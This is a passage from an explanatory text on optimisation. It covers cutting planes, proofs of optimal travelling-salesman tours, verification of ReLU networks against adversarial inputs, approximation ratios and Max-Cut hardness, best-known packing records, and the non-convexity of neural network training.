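The left side is even and the right side is odd, so there is no solution. But if the variables can be fractions, setting them all to ½ works. After a solver has fixed any 50 of them to 0 or 1, the other 51 can still make up the total with fractions, so the solver cannot discard any piece until it has fixed at least 51 variables. The tree therefore has at least 2⁵¹ leaves, about two million billion.

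A *cutting plane*, an extra linear constraint that every whole-number solution satisfies but the relaxation's current solution violates, settles the same problem without branching. Here the variables sum to 50.5, but whole numbers can't have a sum between 50 and 50.5, so the sum must be at most 50. Adding this constraint leaves the relaxation with no feasible point. Modern solvers look for cuts at many nodes of the tree, a combination called *branch and cut*.

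Cuts don't remove the difficulty altogether, since some problems have no short proof of any kind if NP ≠ coNP.

### The longest tours with a proof

The *travelling salesman problem* asks for the shortest round trip through a list of stops. Each link between two stops has a variable, which is 1 if the tour uses the link and 0 if not. The usual relaxation allows each variable to take any value from 0 to 1, and requires the variables for the links at each stop to add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once.

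In a small example, a tour must visit two villages of three houses each. Houses in the same village are 1 km apart, and houses in different villages are 10 km apart. The relaxation's best solution is not a tour but a separate triangle in each village, with a total length of 6 km. The relaxation lacks the rule that the links leaving any group of stops must add up to at least 2. If the links between the villages add up to c, the total length is 6 + 9c km, so adding the cut c ≥ 2 raises the bound from 6 to 24 km. A tour of 24 km exists, so this cut closes the gap.

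There is one such *subtour* rule for nearly every way of dividing the stops into two groups. A program can't list them all, but it can quickly find one that the current solution breaks, and it usually needs only a small fraction of them. This works very well on real maps. A team led from the University of Waterloo used it to find the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the university's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*, the tour takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days, and no reordering of the stops saves even one second of estimated walking time. The number of possible tours is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros.

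Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the data on 10 December 2024, found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour, and found the optimal tour the next day. Proving it optimal took until 2025 and about 44 years of processor time, as the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains. The search tree had only 2,121 subproblems, whereas the tree for an earlier tour of 49,603 historic sites in the United States had 830,505. For the Korean tour, the team spent much longer on cutting planes and tried 16 ways of splitting each subproblem before choosing one. They can't say how much of the improvement was luck, because such a computation takes too long to repeat many times.

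This is the largest road-map problem with a proven optimum. A slightly larger solved problem, with 85,900 points, comes from the layout of a computer chip and was solved in 2005–06 (University of Waterloo, *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*). *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) published the tree as a certificate for that tour. The 32-megabyte file contains the tour, the splits, the cutting planes and a set of dual weights for every leaf.

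The checking program first confirms that each cutting plane holds for all tours. With all the cuts in place, the relaxation at the root gives a lower bound of 142,381,678.19, about 963 less than the tour's length of 142,382,641. The dual weights give the amount the bound would rise if a tour had to use a given link. If that rise is more than the gap, no better tour uses the link, and the program can ignore it. This leaves 265,259 of the 3.7 billion links. The program then follows the tree and confirms that the bound at every leaf is above 142,382,640. All lengths are whole numbers, so no tour is shorter than 142,382,641.

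The original computation took more than 136 years of processor time. Checking it took about 569 hours. Nearly all of that time went to 826 cutting planes that matched no known type, and the leaf bounds took 70 seconds. The checker corrects the stored weights for rounding, as in the diet problem, and adds them up exactly, so it doesn't need a linear programming solver.

A small gap at the root doesn't guarantee a small search tree. In *TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints*, Vercesi and Buchanan (2026) constructed problems that need an exponentially long list of subtour rules. If any rule on the list is left out, the model can return disconnected loops that are cheaper than the best tour. When the distance from A to B may differ from the distance back, the list grows at least in proportion to 1.618ⁿ for n stops, or about 123-fold for every ten stops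 added. They also built such problems from ordinary points in the plane. On these, the running time of Concorde, the program behind the record tours, grows exponentially with the number of stops, even though the relaxation's bound is extremely close to the optimum.

### The worst input to a neural network

Checking that a trained neural network is safe is the same kind of problem. Suppose a network classifies a photograph correctly, and someone may change each pixel slightly. The *margin* is the network's score for the right label minus its score for a wrong one, so the network makes that mistake when the margin is negative. The weights are now fixed, and the variables are the pixels. To rule out the mistake, we must show that the lowest margin over all permitted changes is above zero, but the margin is not a convex function of the pixels.

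An *attack* is a local search for a low margin, usually by gradient descent from one or more starting points. An input with a negative margin proves the network unsafe. If the attack fails to find one, it shows only that the minimum is no higher than the lowest margin it found. A *verifier* computes a lower bound on the minimum margin, and a bound above zero proves that no permitted change causes that mistake.

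Most of these networks are built from *ReLU* units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two such units is enough to show how verifiers work:

margin = 0.6 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5).

The margin is 0.6 for negative x, falls to 0.1 at x = 0.5, and stays there. To get a lower bound, a verifier replaces each unit by a straight line on the safe side. The first unit lowers the margin, so the verifier needs a line above it, and the line (x + 1)/2 joins its two ends. The second raises the margin, so the verifier needs a line below it, and s(x − 0.5) will do for any slope s between 0 and 1. With s = 0 the bound is −0.4. The best slope, ½, gives

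margin ≥ 0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + (x − 0.5)/2 = −0.15.

This bound is negative, so it doesn't show whether the network is safe. The solver then branches on whether the first unit is on or off. If x ≤ 0, both units output 0 and the margin is 0.6. If x ≥ 0, the first unit outputs exactly x and the second outputs at least x − 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.6 − x + x − 0.5 = 0.1. The margin is positive in both leaves, which proves the network safe.

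If the constant were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the lowest margin would be −0.1. But an attack that started at x = −0.5, where the margin would be 0.4, would stop there because the slope is zero.

In a large network, *bound propagation* works backwards from the margin, replacing one layer of units at a time with lines, until it has a linear function of the pixels that lies below the margin. Setting each pixel to whichever end of its range lowers this function gives its minimum. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to improve the α values, which are slopes such as s, and the β values, which are dual weights on branching conditions such as "this unit is on". Any permitted α and β give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop the ascent early and still have a proven bound. It runs many subproblems in parallel on a graphics processor and adds cutting planes to tighten the bounds.

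Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear over the remaining inputs and the relaxation is exact. The method therefore always finishes in principle, but with k undecided units the search tree can have 2ᵏ leaves.

An annual competition tests how well this works in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the 2026 edition, which set thirteen tools 3,618 problems on 553 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple, a baseline that runs an attack and then bound propagation without branching, came ninth, ahead of four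 other tools.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| TLLVerifyBench | two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 |

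These are the sizes of the problems that were set, and a tool scores nothing on a problem if it runs out of time. The number of parameters is not always a good guide to difficulty, because a verifier can finely split the ranges of two inputs however large the network is, but cannot do the same for 150,000 inputs. Even the largest of these networks is much smaller than current language models, which have billions of parameters.

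A correct answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe", earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A tool that calls a network unsafe must produce an input that proves it, but a verdict of "safe" stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which came twelfth, relies on this difference. It searches for bad inputs and may report "safe" when the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. These verdicts are not proofs, and its developer calls them "high-confidence but unsound".

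Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a network safe while another earned credit for an input just outside the permitted set. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output violates the safety property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's verdict of "safe".

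A verifier can try to avoid branching by finding a tight enough relaxation. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) bounds the lowest output of a ReLU network over a box of inputs. It writes each unit's input as p − q, where p and q are non-negative and pq = 0, so p is the unit's output. The relaxation replaces all the products of these variables with a matrix that must be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. The standard semidefinite relaxation leaves out the second condition, which is valid because products of non-negative numbers are non-negative. Matrices that satisfy both conditions are called *doubly non-negative*.

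They tested the relaxation on small networks with two inputs and random weights, 100 for each size, and compared its bounds with exact answers from an exhaustive solver. The relaxation was exact on all but two networks, while the standard relaxation became looser as the networks grew. To save memory, the method stores the large matrix as a product of two thin ones. This makes the problem non-convex again, so the method's answer counts as a lower bound only if a separate test certifies it. The method reached the relaxation's true optimum for 84% to 100% of the networks, depending on their size, and the test never certified a wrong answer.

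The certification test is a semidefinite program as large as the original relaxation, so for now the faster method offers little benefit to a user who needs the proof. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the relaxation is still exact for larger networks with trained weights.

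## When can the ratio of the achieved value to the best value be computed?

A solver that runs out of time leaves two numbers, the best value it found and a lower bound. People often want a single number instead, and the usual choice is the *approximation ratio*, the achieved value divided by the optimal value:

ρ = f(x)/f*.

If all values are positive, a ratio of 1.05 in a minimisation problem means that the solution costs 5% more than necessary. But the definition rearranges to

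f* = f(x)/ρ.

We can evaluate f(x), so dividing it by the exact ratio gives the optimal value f*. Computing the ratio is therefore NP-hard whenever finding f* is. Approximating the ratio is no easier than approximating f*, because a ratio known to within 1% gives f* to within about 1%.

For the partition polynomial from the section on hardness, even deciding whether the ratio at the origin is finite is as hard as the partition problem. The polynomial's value at the origin is n, the number of stones, and its optimal value is 0 exactly when the stones divide into two piles of equal weight. The ratio is therefore infinite if such a division exists and finite if not.

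Keld Helsgaun's first tour of the 81,998 Korean bars has a ratio of 1.0009, but nobody could be sure of that until a proof showed that his later tour was optimal.

Computing the ratio requires the optimal value but not a point that attains it. In the diet problem, the merchant can earn at most 9, which by strong duality is also the shopper's minimum cost. A shopping list that costs 11 therefore has a ratio of 11/9, or about 1.22, even if the best list is unknown.

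The ratio can also be estimated for large cases of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model of a *spin glass*, a disordered magnet. The model has n variables, each 1 or −1, and every pair has a random number gᵢⱼ drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The aim is to maximise the sum of gᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs, divided by n^1.5. This is NP-hard for an arbitrary table of numbers, but for random tables Giorgio Parisi derived a formula in 1979 for the value that the maximum approaches as n grows, and Michel Talagrand proved it in 2006. The limit is about 0.763 for almost every random table, although the formula doesn't give the values of the variables that achieve the maximum. A method that reaches 0.74 on a huge random table therefore has a ratio of about 0.97.

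The formula also makes it possible to prove that a method is optimal in the limit. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October, lists such a theorem for QAOA, a quantum optimisation algorithm, when the number of variables goes to infinity first.

### What a lower bound gives

If f* is unknown but someone has proved a lower bound L above zero, the ratio lies in a known range:

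1 ≤ ρ ≤ f(x)/L.

Suppose a city wants every street to have a camera at one end or the other, using as few cameras as possible. This NP-hard problem is called *vertex cover*. A simple method is to pick any street without a camera, put cameras at both of its ends, and repeat until every street has one. No two of the picked streets share a junction, so any solution needs a separate camera for each of them. If the method picks k streets, it uses 2k cameras and any solution needs at least k, so the ratio of the number used to the minimum is at most 2.

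On a ring of five streets, the method picks two streets and installs four cameras. Three would be enough, so the true ratio is about 1.33, but the lower bound that the method produces shows only that the ratio is at most 2. The ratio is at most 2 for every city, which makes 2 an *approximation guarantee*. The proof uses only the lower bound, not f*.

### A ratio needs a natural zero

The two-valley function (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has a spurious minimum with value 0.294 and an optimal value of −0.305. Their ratio, −0.96, is meaningless as a measure of how close the spurious minimum is to optimal. Adding a large enough constant to the function makes both values positive without changing the ranking of the points, but the ratio then depends on the constant.

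| Constant added | Value at 0.960 | Optimal value | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.294 | −0.305 | 0.600 | −0.96 |
| 0.31 | 0.604 | 0.005 | 0.600 | 132 |
| 1 | 1.294 | 0.695 | 0.600 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 10.294 | 9.695 | 0.600 | 1.06 |

An author could report almost any ratio above 1 for the same point by choosing the constant added to the objective. The absolute gap doesn't depend on this constant, but it does depend on the units. Measuring a cost in pence instead of pounds multiplies the gap by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is therefore informative when the zero point isn't arbitrary, as with a length, a number of cameras or a total cost.

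Solvers usually report a percentage, the absolute gap divided by the absolute value of one of the two numbers, which has the same weakness as the ratio. They also differ in which number they divide by. For the point at 0.960 and the lower bound of −0.3225 from the first section, Gurobi divides by the value found and gives 210%. SCIP divides by the smaller of the two in absolute value, and returns infinity if their signs differ, as they do here. *FrontierCO* (2025), a benchmark for machine-learning solvers, compares the value found with an optimal or best-known value and divides by the larger of the two, but sets the result to 100% if the signs differ. At 0.960 the result is 100% for the original function, 46% after adding 1 and 5.8% after adding 10.

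A large constant in the objective can make a solver stop at a needlessly expensive solution. Several solvers stop by default when the percentage gap falls below 0.01%. Suppose a delivery company's model includes a fixed cost of 1 billion for its warehouses and about 500,000 for the routes the solver is choosing. Then 0.01% of the total is about 100,000, so the solver may stop with routes that cost 20% more than they need to. Leaving the fixed cost out of the model avoids this.

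### Max-Cut on a ring of five

In the *Max-Cut* problem, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Zero is a natural starting point, since it means that no link is cut. Max-Cut is a maximisation problem, so the ratio is at most 1, and a proved upper bound U plays the part of L:

(links cut)/U ≤ ρ ≤ 1.

Suppose five points are linked in a ring. No split into two groups cuts all five links, because the groups can't alternate around an odd loop. Putting points 1 and 3 in one group and 2, 4 and 5 in the other cuts four, so the optimal value is 4.

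Such a short argument rarely exists for a larger network, and the standard upper bound comes from a semidefinite relaxation. Let xᵢ be 1 if point i is in one group and −1 if it is in the other. A link between i and j contributes (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 to the cut, which is 1 if the link is cut and 0 if not. The relaxation replaces each xᵢ with an arrow vᵢ of length 1 that can point in any direction in n-dimensional space, and replaces xᵢxⱼ with the dot product vᵢ·vⱼ, the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. The relaxation becomes the original problem when the arrows must all lie on one line, so its best value is at least as large as the largest cut.

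On the ring, the best arrows lie in a plane, each turned 144° from the one before. The cosine of 144° is −0.809, so each link contributes 0.9045 and the total is 4.52. The proof that no other arrows do better starts from the cut, which is a quarter of the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links. That sum is a quadratic function whose largest eigenvalue is 3.618, and the squares of the five variables add up to 5, so the cut is at most 5 × 3.618/4 = 4.52. Applying the same inequality to each coordinate of the arrows and adding the results gives the same limit.

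The ratio for the cut of 4 is therefore at least 4/4.52, or 0.884. But the number of cut links is a whole number, so the best cut has at most 4 links, and the ratio is exactly 1.

### Cutting with a random plane

Goemans and Williamson, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, found a way to turn the arrows back into a cut:

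1. Solve the relaxation to get one arrow for each point.
2. Choose a random plane through the origin (in n dimensions, a hyperplane).
3. Put the points whose arrows lie on one side in the first group, and the rest in the second.

The random plane will probably separate arrows that point in nearly opposite directions. Two arrows at an angle θ lie in a flat sheet, which the plane crosses in a line, and every direction of that line is equally likely. The line separates the arrows if it falls within the angle between them, which happens with probability θ/π, or θ/180 in degrees. In the relaxation, the link between them counts for (1 − cos θ)/2.

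| Angle between the arrows | Chance that the plane cuts the link | Contribution to the relaxation | Chance ÷ contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.333 | 0.250 | 1.333 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.889 |
| 133.6° | 0.742 | 0.845 | 0.879 |
| 144° | 0.800 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column is 2θ/(π(1 − cos θ)). Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 − cos θ = θ sin θ, which holds at about 133.6°, and the minimum there is 0.87856. So whatever the angles are, each link's chance of being cut is at least 0.87856 times its contribution to the relaxation. Adding up the links,

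expected cut ≥ 0.87856 × relaxed value ≥ 0.87856 × best cut.

The guarantee applies to the average over random planes, so in practice the user draws many planes and keeps the best cut. On the ring of five, a random plane cuts each link with probability 0.8, so the average cut has 4 links. No cut has more than 4, so almost every plane gives an optimal cut.

The two inequalities also imply that the relaxation's value is at most 1/0.87856 times the value of the best cut, or about 14% too high. Researchers once conjectured that the ring of five was the worst case, but for some networks the relaxation's value comes arbitrarily close to this limit.

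After a run, the user can divide the size of the cut found by the relaxation's value for that network, which usually gives a better lower bound on the ratio than the general guarantee. The guarantee also improves when nearly all the links can be cut. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that if the best cut contains a fraction 1 − ε of the links, for small ε, the expected cut contains about 1 − (2/π)√ε of them. With ε = 0.01, the best cut contains 99% of the links and the method cuts at least about 93.6% on average, a ratio of 0.945.

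The 0.878 guarantee requires that no link has a negative weight. A negative weight reverses the inequality for its link, so the guarantee doesn't extend to spin glasses, where about half the weights are negative.

### Why no method guarantees more than 0.878

Assigning each point to one side or the other by a coin toss cuts half the links on average, which guarantees an average ratio of at least 0.5. For two decades before Goemans and Williamson's work, nobody knew a substantially better guarantee. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing more than 16/17, about 0.941, is NP-hard. That left open whether an efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio between 0.878 and 0.941, a question that became tied to the *Unique Games Conjecture*.

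A *unique game* is a list of constraints on pairs of variables that can each take k values. For each value of either variable in a pair, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. Max-Cut is a unique game with k = 2 in which every constraint requires its two variables to differ. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, it is easy to find, because choosing a value for one variable forces the values of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on. There are only k first choices to try.

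In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes very hard as soon as a few constraints have to fail. For example, if each variable can take enough values, it would be NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from games in which none satisfies more than 1%. He conjectured the same for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0.

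Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell showed that, if the conjecture is true, two kinds of network are NP-hard to tell apart for any angle θ above 90°. In the first kind, some cut contains a fraction (1 − cos θ)/2 of the links, and in the second, no cut contains more than θ/π, give or take an arbitrarily small margin. The two middle columns of the table list these fractions. At 133.6° they are 84.5% and 74.2%. A Max-Cut method with a guarantee above 0.87856 would tell the two kinds apart, because it would return a cut of more than 74.2% for every network of the first kind and never for one of the second.

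The conjecture is true. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a version that the proof checker Lean has verified. The proof translates 3-SAT into unique games, for every pair of percentages. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, says it relies on a completely new code with a recursive construction. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also contains a direct proof, without unique games, that beating the Goemans-Williamson constant is NP-hard. This proof starts from older hardness results and applies even when all links have the same weight.

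So 0.87856 is the best guarantee that any polynomial-time method can give for Max-Cut, unless P = NP.

Another direct proof in the collection shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio below 2 by any fixed amount for vertex cover, so the simple method of putting cameras at both ends of a street has essentially the best possible constant. Another shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant ratio for *Min-UnCut*, the problem of leaving as few links uncut as possible. This is true even though the best division of the points is the same as in Max-Cut, because the cut and uncut links always add up to the total.

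Suppose the best division of a network with 1,000 links cuts 990 of them, and a method finds one that cuts 940. The ratio is 940/990, or about 0.95, if we count cut links, but 60/10, or 6, if we count uncut links. The same thing happened in the two-valley problem, where moving the zero changed the ratio from 1.06 to 132. A guarantee of being "within 12% of the best" can therefore be weak for someone who cares about the links that remain uncut.

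### Test problems with a known answer

Researchers comparing methods often need this ratio for problems too large to solve exactly. One way to get it is to choose a solution first, then construct a problem for which that solution is the best.

The ratio can be computed when a problem's designer builds in a solution that is almost certainly the best one. Researchers call such problems *planted*. For example, suppose the task is to find the largest group of people who are all linked to each other in a network of 1,000 people, where each pair is linked with probability ½. The largest such group usually has about 15 members. Before publishing the network, the designer picks 25 people at random and links them all to each other. The chance that some outsider happens to be linked to all 25, which would make a larger group, is about 1 in 34,000. The designer can therefore take 25 as the best value,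 and a method that finds a group of 15 has a ratio of 15/25, or 0.6.

Finding 25 hidden people among 1,000 is believed to be hard, but many planted problems are unintentionally easy. If the designer of a Max-Cut problem splits the points into two groups and adds links only between them, the best cut contains every link, and it can be found by giving linked points opposite colours. A designer might instead choose a solution and a set of dual weights first, then construct an objective for which the weights prove the solution optimal. The solution is then known to be optimal, but the relaxation is tight for every problem built this way, so a semidefinite solver can find it. A good score on such problems is weak evidence that a method will do well where the relaxation is loose.

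### Estimates from statistics

For some random problems, such as the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass, theory predicts the optimal value for large n, but the prediction can be slightly off at ordinary sizes. The predicted maximum for this model is 0.763, while simulations with n = 1,000 put the average maximum near 0.756. A method that reaches 0.74 at that size therefore has a ratio of about 0.98, instead of the 0.97 given by the large-n prediction.

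The same constant appears in Max-Cut. In a random network of n points with d links each, where d is large, the best cut has close to n(d/4 + 0.763√d/2) links. Trevisan (2017), in *Scribe Notes of Lecture 4*, shows that on random networks semidefinite programs can both find a cut that exceeds half the links by a multiple of n√d and certify an upper bound on the best cut. But the certified bound is close to n(d/4 + √d/2), with 1 in place of 0.763. With 100 links per point, the best cut has about 28.8 links per point and the bound is about 30.0. Even for an optimal cut, the ratio that can be certified is therefore only 0.96, although the statistical estimate puts it near 1.

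The certified bound may be weaker because it must hold for every network that satisfies the checks, whereas a prediction for typical networks can be wrong for a particular one, for instance because somebody has planted a large cut in it. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) plants large cuts in networks with three or four links per point. The construction joins many copies of a small network with an unusually large cut at random into a large network that keeps the large cut. If no fast method can tell the result from a random network, then no fast method can certify a bound below that cut for random networks. The paper used AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for programs, to find suitable small networks with as many as 163 points. The resulting limits match the best known certificates to within an error in the third decimal place, but they depend on the unproved assumption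 that no fast method can tell the two kinds of network apart.

### Best-known values

The most common stand-in for f* is the best value anyone has reported. For a minimisation problem it can only be too high, so dividing by it makes the ratio look smaller than it really is. With a proved lower bound as well, the true ratio is confined to a range:

f(x)/(best-known value) ≤ ρ ≤ f(x)/L.

The left end moves whenever somebody sets a new record. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve set records for several geometry problems that people had worked on for years, such as fitting 11 regular hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible regular hexagon. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its method, in which a language model repeatedly alters the better programs in a population and an automatic evaluator scores the results.

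Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, wrote some of these problems as ordinary optimisation models and gave them to two unmodified general-purpose global solvers, SCIP and FICO Xpress. The solvers matched most of the records and beat several, often within minutes. A month later, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, did slightly better on the hexagons. Their language model writes one routine that improves a packing and another that disturbs it, and the search alternates between the two, keeping only improvements. It found two differently arranged packings, with sides of 3.9269 and 3.9245, that both beat AlphaEvolve's.

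The table follows the ratio of the best packing that people had found without such tools, which has a side of 3.9434.

| Reference value | Side of the large hexagon | Ratio of the 3.9434 packing |
|---|---|---|
| Human record | 3.9434 | 1.0000 |
| AlphaEvolve | 3.9301 | 1.0034 |
| SCIP and Xpress | 3.9249 | 1.0047 |
| ImprovEvolve | 3.9245 | 1.0048 |
| Proved lower bound | 3.3166 | at most 1.1890 |

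The packing didn't change, but its reported ratio rose three times in about a year. The lower bound in the last row is √11, because the large hexagon must have at least the total area of the 11 small ones. From these numbers, we can prove only that the true ratio is between 1.0048 and 1.1890. The new records have ratios below 1 when measured against the old ones. A true ratio can't be below 1 in a minimisation problem, so the old records were not optimal.

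Another problem is to place 32 circles in a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached 2.93794 and the solvers 2.93957. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026), a longer follow-up by the same team, also gives a short proof of an upper bound. The circles' total area is at most 1, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. For a given sum of squares, the sum of the radii is largest when they are all equal, so it is at most √(32/π), or 3.1915. The best possible sum is therefore between 2.93957 and 3.1915, which puts the ratio for AlphaEvolve's packing between 0.9205 and 0.9994.

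The solvers' own first bound is much weaker than the one from this argument. It lets every circle have a radius of ½, which gives a total of 16 and certifies a ratio of only 0.18. The gap between the packing and the bound from this argument is 8.57% of the packing's total, or 7.9% of the bound.

When records differ in the fourth or fifth decimal place, the packings also need to be checked for validity. Nonlinear solvers typically allow constraint violations of about one part in a million, and their solutions tend to use this tolerance, so a packing may look better only because its shapes overlap slightly. Berthold and colleagues tightened the constraints, adjusted the solutions afterwards, and reported only packings that showed no constraint violations when checked at a computer's normal precision.

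For the circle problems, the solvers typically came within 1% of the best-known value in a few seconds. Proving optimality was much harder. When the team packed regular polygons into larger ones, the solvers proved optimality for one or two inner polygons and for some cases with up to five. From six onwards, the lower bound generally stayed at the value implied by the areas alone. The median gap was between 9.9% and 15.2%, depending on the shapes.

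They also packed up to 30 copies of each of the five Platonic solids, such as cubes and tetrahedra, into the smallest version of each that they could find. For most of these 750 problems, nobody had reported a packing before, so the new packing is the best known and its ratio to the best-known value is exactly 1. The median gap to the proved bound ranges from 14.5% to 33.3%.

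## Does it matter that neural network training is non-convex?

Training adjusts a network's weights while the example inputs stay fixed, whereas verification fixes the weights and varies the inputs. The training objective, called the *loss*, measures how badly the network's outputs match the examples. It is almost never convex, and finding the best weights is NP-hard even for tiny networks. Yet gradient descent routinely trains networks with billions of weights.

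### Swapping two units

Take a network with two ReLU units, one input x and no other weights:

output = max(0, ax) + max(0, bx).

The training data are two examples, x = 1 and x = −1, both with a correct output of 1, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. With a = 1 and b = −1, the first unit gives the right output for x = 1 and the second for x = −1, so the loss is 0. Swapping the units gives a = −1 and b = 1, and the loss is still 0 because only the order of the units has changed. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, the output is always 0, and the loss is 2. The loss is therefore not convex, since a convex function that is 0 at both settings would be at most 0 halfway between them.

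The same happens in larger networks. Reordering k hidden units gives k! settings with the same loss, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ settings for 20 units. If the loss were convex, the average of these settings would have a loss no higher than theirs. But in the average every unit has the same weights, so the layer can do no more than a single unit could. The loss is therefore non-convex whenever the task needs two different units.

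This symmetry does no harm by itself, because the reordered minima are equally good. But the small network also has a spurious minimum. If a and b both start positive, both units output 0 at x = −1, and small changes to the weights don't change that. From a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, gradient descent settles at a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, where the error on the first example is 0 and the loss is 1.

### Finding the best weights is hard

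In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest studied a network with n inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights classify every training example correctly.

Their proof encodes a puzzle called set splitting, which asks whether some items can be divided between two boxes so that no group from a given list ends up entirely in one box. Suppose the items are 1, 2 and 3, and the groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The training set has a negative example for each item, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and a positive example for each group, (1,1,0) and (0,1,1), plus the positive example (0,0,0). Each hidden unit defines a plane that cuts some negative examples off from the origin, and the items it cuts off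 go into its box. Six more examples force the output unit to label a point positive only when neither plane cuts it off. A plane that cut off both (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) would also cut off their sum, the positive example (1,1,0), so no box can contain a whole group. Here items 1 and 3 can share a box, because the plane −x₁ + 3x₂ − x₃ = −½ cuts off only their two examples.

Blum and Rivest also pointed out that changing the network can avoid some hard cases. If the output unit instead turns on only when exactly one hidden unit is on, training is still NP-complete when inputs can take three values. But a single unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can classify every data set that this network can, and linear programming can train it in polynomial time.

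Training ReLU networks can be harder still. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) proved this for networks with two inputs, one hidden layer and two outputs. Deciding whether such a network can fit the data exactly is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables, with integer coefficients, has a real root. Problems no harder than this one form the class ∃ℝ, the *existential theory of the reals*, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is larger. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) had already established the same hardness for specially designed networks and conjectured it for ordinary ones.

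The proof uses the slopes of the network's output as the variables of an equation. A training example placed where several sloping strips overlap forces their slopes to satisfy a linear equation. A second output allows equations of the form X · Y = 1, which one output cannot encode. With one output the problem is in NP, so a short certificate exists whenever there is a good choice of weights. With two outputs, some data sets made of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. As with the semidefinite programs whose answers fill gigabytes, part of the obstacle is writing down the exact answer. Approximate weights may be much shorter to write down, and Bertschinger and colleagues leave open whether approximate training is in NP. For activation functions that involve exponentials, exact training might not be decidable, according to the survey *The Existential Theory of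 the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

These theorems concern the worst case, and they apply only when there is enough data to constrain the network. If a ReLU network has more hidden units than there are examples, and no two examples have the same input but different labels, some choice of weights fits the data exactly.

### A loss that reaches zero certifies itself

A sum of squared errors can't be negative, so 0 is a lower bound on the loss that needs no computation. The optimality gap is therefore at most the loss. A network with a loss of 0.001 is within 0.001 of optimal, and a loss of 0 proves that no other weights give a lower loss, even if the problem is non-convex.

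Large networks can reach zero training error, the lowest possible, even though their training is non-convex. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that standard image classifiers trained on randomly assigned labels still learned to give every training image its assigned label. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

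The certificate fails if the loss stops above zero. Suppose the data contain the same input twice, once labelled 0 and once labelled 1. The best possible output is ½, so the loss cannot fall below 0.5. A run that stops at 0.5 has found the optimum, but its loss curve looks like that of a run stuck at a poor local optimum. *Weight decay*, a penalty on the squares of the weights that many practitioners add to the loss, also raises the lowest possible loss above zero.

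### Why gradient descent often gets there

The section on convex problems mentioned the *Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition*, which for some μ > 0 requires

½‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ μ(f(x) − f*) for all x.

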